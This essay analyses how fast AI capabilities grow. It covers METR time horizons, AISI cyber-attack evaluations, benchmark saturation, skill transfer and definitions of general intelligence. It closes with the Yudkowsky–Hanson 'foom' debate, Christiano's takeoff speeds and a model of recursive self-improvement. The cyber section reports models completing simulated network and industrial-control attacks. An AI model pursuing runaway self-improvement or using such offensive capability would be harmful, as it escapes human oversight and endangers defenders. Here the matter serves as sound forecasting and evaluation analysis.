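The human times also involved some guesswork. One METR researcher timed himself on a set of maths questions. For questions that many people fail, METR divided the time by the human success rate, so a 20-minute competition question that only one person in ten can solve counts as 200 minutes of work.

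The method doesn't work when longer tasks aren't much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of half an hour or more. Extending that shallow trend to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. METR left video out of its main comparison for this reason. It also found that the price of a freelance programming job hardly predicted whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, so a horizon measured in dollars would not have worked either.

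### General models and a specialist

Nearly all the systems in this comparison are general models that METR assessed on one category at a time. A model's maths horizon can grow because its developers trained it on more maths or because they made the whole model larger or better. Exponential growth on a maths test is therefore weak evidence that training on maths alone would have produced the same growth.

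Tesla's system is the exception. Its developers built it for a single task, and it improved the most slowly. At 20 months per doubling, a system improves eightfold in five years, compared with about 33,000-fold at four months per doubling.

Specialised systems can improve quickly. AlphaGo, like self-driving software, was built for one task, and its playing strength doubled about once a month. Driving is also the only category that METR measured on real use instead of a benchmark. Developers can run a programming test thousands of times and score it automatically, while a car meets rare situations on real roads, where its mistakes have serious consequences. Because the study includes only one specialised system, we cannot separate the effect of specialisation from the effect of working in the real world.

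### Faster doubling in 2026

In January 2026, METR revised its software estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. The first four horizons in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
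| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The doubling time since 2019 was about 6.5 months. For models from 2023 onwards it was 4.3 months, and for models from 2024 onwards it was 2.9 months. METR had earlier compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which grows faster than any exponential, and the exponential fitted much better. METR saw no slowdown that would justify fitting a sigmoid, though the early part of a sigmoid would look the same as an exponential.

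The choice of tasks affects these rates. For the same models, the new task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 5.4 to 4.3 months.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's next major update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimating a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. Early that year, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had predicted that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The November estimate shows no clear slowdown so far. It lies between METR's January estimates of 2.9 and 4.3 months, but the tasks have changed since then.

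The update added some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less capable at such tasks, but a single round of testing can't show how fast they are improving.

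### Hacking tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that these time horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, measured at 80% reliability. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the revised trend predicted.

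AISI couldn't tell whether these two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's limited test suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI expected that without the cap, their success rates would be too high to calculate a reliable horizon.

The models could still improve on longer exercises. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI warns that these results don't show how the models would do against a company that is actively defending its systems.

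### Why percentages run out

A benchmark that reports only a percentage can measure little further progress once scores approach 100%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems from the research institute Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

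The score rose about twentyfold in 14 months, which is one doubling every 3.3 months. If that growth had continued, the score would have passed 100% within four days.

The same two scores give different growth rates when they are expressed in other ways. The share of problems the best model got wrong fell from 95% to 2.4%, halving every 2.6 months. The odds of a correct answer rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, doubling every 1.5 months. We also can't tell from two scores whether any of these quantities changed steadily in between.

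A time horizon would avoid the fixed limit of 100%, but only while the benchmark has problems that the best models can't solve. In July 2025, METR listed FrontierMath as a candidate for future time-horizon estimates because it had a much higher ceiling than other question-and-answer tests. By September 2026, FrontierMath's hardest tier was saturated too.

### Do the tests still have enough hard tasks?

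METR's own suite had the same problem by early 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to estimate the model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the suite provided little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon.

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

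The time people need for the longest tasks is also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are double the true times, the measured horizons of the newest models could include a doubling that never happened.

The earlier part of the trend doesn't depend on such long tasks. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew about 60-fold in 29 months, doubling every 4.9 months. Even if GPT-4's true horizon was at the top of its interval and GPT-5's was at the bottom, the horizon grew 17-fold, so the growth is well established. The exact rate is uncertain, because the doubling time would be about seven months in that case and three and a half with the opposite errors.

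In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of around 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra doesn't take that number literally but considers the January forecast much too conservative.

METR's longer tasks should make newer estimates more precise. But these tasks take work to write, and if the horizon grows tenfold in a year, an eight-hour task that is hard today could be easy within months.

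### Did researchers choose categories that were likely to improve?

As METR acknowledges, the trend could also be misleading because of which tasks researchers test. Benchmark designers tend to pick areas where they expect progress soon, since a test that every model fails for years is not very useful. Benchmark tasks are also easy to run and score, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

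Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this objection some support. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers and AI companies have made a special effort. It found no comparable acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but Epoch AI cautions that it could have missed a change because it had only about a year of data on that benchmark from before reasoning models.

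Computer use is evidence on the other side, because agents were poor at it in 2025 and their horizons still grew about as fast as those in maths. But this is only one area, and METR says it doesn't know whether other categories with short horizons will catch up or stagnate. Its benchmarks also leave out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

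In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the measure more broadly, arguing that the tasks are contrived and that METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample of its peers. METR admits much of the first point in its paper. Its tasks involve no other people or agents, resources are rarely limited, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences.

The objection about human times matters less for the growth rate than for the length of the horizon. If METR's participants take twice as long as a typical expert on every task, every horizon is double what it should be, but the doubling time is correct. The growth rate is wrong only if that ratio changes with the length of the task. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its participants start without the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs.

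Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, because the horizon on real work could grow at a different rate as well as being shorter. To find out, we need data from real work over time.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI published some of this data in *Research acceleration* on 18 November 2026. It estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help when its researchers delegate the tasks as part of their work.

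| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates for August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

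We can use METR's curve to roughly convert these success rates into time horizons. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks and draw the curve through both points, the 50% horizon is about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a rate of one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon, calculated the same way, rises only from 13 minutes to 16, a rate of one doubling every 19 months.

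The two growth rates differ because success rose more, relative to where it started, on the longer tasks. This flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks. The 80% figures are also much less reliable because they come from extending the curve to tasks roughly ten times shorter than those in the table.

Part of the improvement may come from how researchers choose tasks. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If they have learned to delegate tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same agents. It could also fall if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents more.

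### Are the well-known charts wrong?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses this data and similar figures from Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. METR has not measured every new model, so Naam estimated the missing horizons from the models' scores on a composite index of AI capabilities. When Naam compared matching models at 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

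The same method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable model available on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

A large gap is plausible because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while a researcher's request often depends on earlier conversations and on code the agent has never seen. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

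But some of the gap may come from the choice of 80%. Naam's essay addresses a criticism about impossible tasks, which are requests that no agent could complete. Suppose 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a β of 0.6, this makes its 80% horizon five times shorter, even though the agent is no worse. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

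METR removes broken tasks from its suite when it finds them, but nobody can remove all of them from everyday work. A fivefold reduction would explain a good part of a 33-fold gap. It's also unclear how many of OpenAI's tasks are really impossible.

The choice of 80% matters even more for the growth rate. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures, the 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October, which agrees with Naam. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much longer than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents are getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. Two measurements seven months apart can't show whether either horizon is growing exponentially.

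## How does progress at one task differ from progress in general ability?

Most of the systems with fast-growing time horizons are general models, while AlphaGo could only play Go. AlphaGo's growth in playing strength would count as little progress in general ability under two well-known definitions of general intelligence, though for different reasons.

### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. An agent's score is

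Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. V, which never exceeds 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count the most.

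Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue's reward in chess is very high, but chess has a small weight in their measure, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. The basic program ranks higher because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. AlphaGo's finished network would score low for the same reason as Deep Blue.

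The weights are controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simplicity behind the weights. K also cannot be computed exactly, so any real test could only approximate the score.

But a program that masters one game scores low under equal weights too. Suppose 1,000 environments count equally and a program starts with a score of 0.1 out of 1 in each.

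| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1000 |
| One environment rises to a perfect 1 | 0.1009 |
| Every environment rises to 0.11 | 0.1100 |
| 100 environments rise to a perfect 1 | 0.1900 |

Complete mastery of one environment adds less than a tenth as much as a gain of 0.01 everywhere.

This result depends on capping scores at 1. If we instead averaged playing strength, starting at 1 in every game, 20 doublings in a single game would multiply strength there by about a million and raise the average to about 1,050. With Elo ratings, the same 20 doublings would add 2,400 points in that game and only 2.4 to the average. A capped score makes more sense for general ability, because a millionfold gain at Go doesn't help a program that fails at the other 999 tasks.

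### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. He objects to measuring skill itself because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Given enough examples, even a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one could master any video game.

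Suppose program A reaches a rating of 3,000 after 5 million games, and program B, with the same built-in knowledge, reaches the same rating after 50,000. They are equally skilled, but B learns 100 times as efficiently. If A keeps training and reaches 4,000, it becomes the better player without becoming more intelligent in Chollet's sense. AlphaGo Zero resembles A in that its three-day training run used 4.9 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000.

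KataGo used computation far more efficiently than ELF OpenGo. But Chollet would attribute the intelligence behind this gain to KataGo's developers, since they could apply the same thinking to many other problems.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. DeepMind has since put the method to practical use, although people had to turn each problem into a game first.

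Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure learning ability more directly. They are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. A test meant to measure general ability can then become another narrow category of task.

### One method, three networks

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi with the same algorithm and network design, and nearly the same settings. But *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for chess or shogi can't play Go well.

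AlphaZero is a general method that produces narrow abilities. Its training for each game starts from random parameters, so a fourth game would take another full training run, however well the program already played chess, shogi and Go.

AlphaZero's score under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence depends on whether the agent is the finished Go network or the whole algorithm, including its training. The network scores very low. The algorithm scores higher because it can learn many board games, but it would still fail in most environments, since it needs exact rules and a person to encode the board and the moves.

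### Does training on one skill improve others?

Transfer occurs when training on one task improves performance on another. AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, so training on one game could not improve its play at another. A language model uses the same network for every task, so training it in mathematics could also change how well it writes code.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at maths and found that most had failed to transfer their gains to other areas. To find out why, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on maths alone, one by reinforcement learning and another by imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

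| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning worked about equally well for maths, but imitation damaged several other skills. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and its choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. Even reinforcement learning helped less on tasks that were less like maths. The maths competition score rose by 43 percentage points, the programming score by 11 and the score for following instructions by less than one.

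Other experiments differ on which skills benefit. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), transfer to logic and puzzles was much weaker than transfer to maths and science. Formatting may explain some of the difference. After training on code, one model in *Can One Domain Help Others?* answered other questions in formats that the scoring program couldn't read, so its score understated its ability.

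A likely reason for the uneven transfer is pre-training, the initial training on a huge collection of text. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that maths, code and science, which are common in that text, improved when the model trained on other subjects. Subjects that are rare in the text hardly improved unless the model trained on them directly. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. AlphaZero began with random parameters, so it had no such abilities.

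Work habits can also transfer between tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. One of these benchmarks consists of software projects that take several hours, far longer than anything in the model's training. The model completed one of its 20 projects before the training and five afterward. The paper attributes the gains to a better way of finishing work, since the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. But the transfer was only from one kind of computer work to another.

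Training on tasks with checkable answers seems to improve open-ended work less than training on open-ended tasks improves checkable work. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on maths problems and on ordinary chat requests. Training on chat, with a second model scoring the answers, improved maths and code nearly as much as training on maths did. The paper also found that gains on open-ended tasks required such a scoring model, and levelled off when an automatic checker supplied the reward. So an AI company that trained only on checkable problems could make rapid progress on them and much less on open-ended work.

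### General models at chess

Chess can also be used to test the reverse, how much skill at one game comes with general ability. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had language models play from a written description of the board, without a list of legal moves. Among the models available in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first, 1,325 rating points above the weakest. All of these models write fluent text, yet this gap is roughly a 2,000-fold difference in playing strength.

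The models ranked differently in different games. At poker, GPT-5.2 came first and won about 47 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per 100 hands, while Gemini 3 Pro lost about 15. Even for general models, a high rating at one game was a poor predictor of skill at another.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, compared newer models with human players. They had each model play 32 games against engines of varying strength and used the results to estimate its rating on the scale of Lichess, an online chess site. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings for dedicated chess engines from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) in April 2026. The two scales are not directly comparable.

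| Player | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | Lichess |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | Lichess |
| QUEEN, a specialised language model | 2,697 | Lichess |
| Median human grandmaster | 2,730 | Lichess |
| Leela Chess Zero | 3,444 | CCRL |
| Stockfish | 3,652 | CCRL |

At these ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5% against a typical grandmaster, and the best engines are far stronger than any grandmaster. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by the time of the comparison, so the best general models may play better than this. Still, two general models that can write software and solve hard maths problems were much weaker at chess than programs that only play chess.

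Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by connecting a small language model to Leela's 240-million-parameter chess network. In each round of training, QUEEN explains a position and then the positions after three promising moves. Another language model merges these explanations into a better one, which QUEEN learns to produce directly. The idea comes from AlphaZero's loop of search and learning, but the chess engine Stockfish filters out mistakes, so QUEEN is partly catching up with an existing engine.

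QUEEN's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 over seven rounds, an average of 131 points a round, or slightly more than one doubling of playing strength each round. This doesn't establish exponential growth, because individual rounds ranged from a gain of 242 points to a loss of 105, and each rating was based on 32 games, so the error is probably over 100 points. The rating also depends on the scale used. Badanin rated QUEEN at only 2,354 from 200 games against a weakened Stockfish.

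Most of QUEEN's early skill depended on the chess network. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the network with a written description of the board, the model's rating before the seven rounds fell from 1,782 to 514, the rating they assign to a model that loses every game. A language model can gain a narrow skill quickly if somebody connects it to a specialist system, but this is very different from gaining the skill through general progress.

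### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring general progress requires a scale that combines many tasks. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a model's overall capability from its scores on different benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI estimates them together from the available scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both of their benchmarks, much as chess players who have never met can be compared through shared opponents.

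The index's scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 12%, GPT-5 would score 50%, and a model rated 170 on the index would score 88%. Unlike these percentages, the index has no maximum as long as Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks.

As with an Elo rating, doubling an ECI value has no meaning, but equal gains in ECI can correspond to multiplying by a constant factor on another scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 therefore correspond to about four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. If the index rises by the same number of points every year and this relation holds, the time horizon grows exponentially.

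The index rose by about 17 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. At five points per doubling, the horizon would double about every three and a half months, which is close to METR's estimates. This rate is rough because it is based on only two models, and it has not been constant. Epoch AI found that progress on the index, among other measures, sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024.

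The index covers only what its benchmarks test. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to get a rating, so Stockfish would not get one. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may rate low despite being very capable in their field. Separate indices for maths, software and cybersecurity show where a model is unusually strong. A model with 160 in maths and 155 overall does as well on maths tests as a typical model with an overall rating of 160. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make a model look more capable than it is.

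### One common factor?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single index would not make sense otherwise. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one common factor explained 75% of the variation in their scores. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the figure was 79%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the main factor explained an even higher share of the variance in scores, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, it typically explains 40% to 60%. The share for AI models may be falling, though. On a set of four benchmarks, it was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The later figure comes from only four models,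 so it is weak evidence of a real change.

The choice of tests also affects how much of the variation in scores a single factor explains. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks like those psychologists use with people, and the main factor explained only 39% of the variation. The analysis also found a second, separate factor, but it was only slightly larger than chance would produce.

A strong common factor doesn't show that one underlying ability causes all the scores. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which raises the correlations. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because older children are taller and know more words. AI companies also train each new model on more of almost everything. The common factor therefore reflects how they have built models so far, and can't predict what would happen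 if a company trained a model on a single skill. Adding chess engines to the data would weaken the pattern, because they play superhuman chess and can do nothing else.

### A bundle of skills or an ability to learn?

One view is that general ability is a large bundle of narrow skills. Chollet traces this view in AI to Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who described the mind as a collection of many specialised processes. If that is right, developers could build systems that master the skills one after another, and AlphaGo was an early example. The strong common factor is compatible with this view, because it could come from companies training many skills at once.

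Even on this view, exponential growth at each skill wouldn't make general ability grow exponentially, because the growth of the average depends on how many new skills developers can add each year. If developers master 20 of the 1,000 equally weighted tasks each year, the average rises in a straight line and they need 50 years to master them all, however far beyond human level each skill goes. If they master one in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and so on, they finish in ten years.

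The opposing view is that narrow training doesn't equip a system to handle tasks nobody prepared it for. Chollet argues that people need planning, memory and learning to play chess well, but a machine can use shortcuts instead, so there is "no clear path from the specific to the general". Naam argues that superhuman maths doesn't automatically bring superhuman judgment in current models, and in METR's tests, models were also weaker at work that needs judgment. A finished list of 1,000 skills would leave out any task that comes up later.

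The evidence from language models fits neither view perfectly. Training on maths alone improved a model's science and programming, which AlphaZero's training on Go could not have done. But the model had already learned from a broad collection of text, so the maths training built on general knowledge from that text. The two views would also differ less if each new skill took less training than the one before. A system that could learn any skill from a few examples would be general in Chollet's sense, even if it stored its skills separately.

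It is still unclear whether AI systems are starting to need less training to learn new skills. Training on 1,700 programming tasks improved Kimi K2.7 Code on six benchmarks, while AlphaGo Zero played millions of games. However, Kimi K2.7 Code already knew how to program. A harder test is to give a system an unfamiliar task and let it practise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced such a benchmark in July, using a complex board game, and its early results suggest that AI systems struggle to learn from their own experience.

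## What does AlphaGo Zero tell us about how fast general AI could improve?

DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 reopened an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned for years that advanced AI could be dangerous, and Robin Hanson, an economist. In 2008 they had debated Yudkowsky's "foom" scenario. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, one of Yudkowsky's essays from that debate, predicts that at some point one AI system will take only weeks or hours to become far more capable than anything else around. Most critics thought this was too fast, but Hanson mainly doubted that a single system could get so far ahead of the others.

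### Yudkowsky's case

AlphaGo Zero used a single neural network and none of the Go theory that humans had developed over centuries, yet it became the strongest version of AlphaGo at that point. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected AI to advance through knowledge of particular fields and through specialised components that many companies would develop and sell to each other, so one lab with a clever design shouldn't get far ahead.

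The post also stresses that Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human within two years. Yudkowsky attributes this just to people improving and simplifying the design. His original argument for foom was mostly about AI that improves itself, but these gains came very fast without that.

Yudkowsky accepts that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo isn't a general AI. But he argues that if even a general AI had to advance slowly, field by field and with help from a large market, then a program with no general intelligence should have had at least as much trouble.

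### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered the next day that the question was how fast one system could improve relative to the rest of the world, across a range of tasks about as wide as the economy. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as algorithms for sorting lists and linear regression for making predictions, and AlphaGo Zero was another.

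Most software solves problems by combining many simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. Hanson expected general intelligence to be similar, so he didn't think a single discovery would complete it. He thought systems that are both strong and broad, such as the human brain, would provide the best evidence, and that one narrow program would provide very little. He also estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. General models have since improved much faster than that estimate suggested.

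### How the premises hold up

AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky most clearly by showing that a system could do without human Go knowledge. Within a day, it overtook an identical network trained on human games. But this was possible only because computers could play millions of games to replace the human ones and score each one exactly. Nobody can generate medical knowledge that way, and the general models that came later started from a huge collection of human writing instead.

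Yudkowsky's view of simple designs has held up better. A language model uses one network for tasks as different as translation, programming and mathematics, which looks more like one powerful tool than a large collection of separate ones. Hanson could reply that companies still do a lot of detailed work on data and training. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says big, lumpy innovations that greatly affect a system's performance could change his mind.

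The evidence is mixed on whether one lab could pull ahead. DeepMind did get far ahead without a market of specialised suppliers, but a simple design is also easier to copy. Facebook and then KataGo copied DeepMind's design, and DeepMind's lead in Go lasted a couple of years.

The speed surprised Yudkowsky himself, who writes that he lost money betting against it, but it surprised some others less. On 8 March 2016, the day before the match with Lee Sedol, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and those on Metaculus gave it 64%. They already knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so the bigger surprise had come earlier. Much of AlphaGo's early lead came from hardware that its rivals didn't have.

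None of this tests the self-improvement at the centre of the foom argument. AlphaGo Zero did get feedback through its own training games, but its progress still slowed within each run.

### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

In February 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in the essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI would transform the world quickly but without a sudden jump. He counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate, so this takeoff is gradual only compared with foom.

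The argument has two main premises. The first is that before anyone builds an AI with enormous effects on the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one with slightly smaller effects. The second is that many people work on a valuable technology, so they tend to find and use the weaker versions first.

Go fits the premise about weaker versions fairly well, since AlphaGo Fan, Lee, Master and Zero came one after another and weaker programs had been improving for decades. But it fits the premise about investment badly, because there was little money in playing Go and DeepMind's team was many times the size of Facebook's. A jump is much less surprising when a company suddenly puts far more people and hardware into a neglected problem, so AlphaGo is weak evidence against gradual progress at tasks that companies already compete over.

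In a late-2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from far less play than earlier programs. He said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Two weeks earlier, he had conceded "an iota of evidence" for the other side.

The steady growth of time horizons since then looks more like what Christiano described, because models became useful long before they could replace researchers. But his own test is about the world economy, which hasn't come close to doubling in four years.

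### When AI supplies the research effort

Skill at AI research helps to produce better AI, whereas skill at Go doesn't help anyone design a better Go program. Parts of AI research also have a clear measure of success. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. At that rate, efficiency doubled about every nine months.

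People did most of that work. To see what changes when AI does it, we can return to the law of research progress, in which efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to R^a · A^(−b), R is research effort and r = a/b. Suppose that AI systems supply all the effort and run on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. Then

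(1/A) · dA/dt = k · A^(a − b)

If a is greater than b, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. If they are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If a is less than b, r is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. The table uses b = 0.5 and an assumed 12 months for the first doubling.

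| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 14 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 5th doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10th doubling | 57 months | 12 months | 2.5 months |
| Time for all ten | 25 years | 10 years | 5 years |

When r is 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 75 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation has to stop holding before then. When r is 0.5, efficiency still grows about a thousandfold in 25 years, even if the number of chips stays the same. With the chess exponents, where r was 0.825, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last.

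Cunningham and colleagues call exponential growth a "knife-edge" in this setting because it requires r to be exactly 1. People can easily produce exponential growth at a narrow task by continually increasing the inputs, but a system that runs only on its own feedback is unlikely to improve exponentially.

### What limited experiment compute changes

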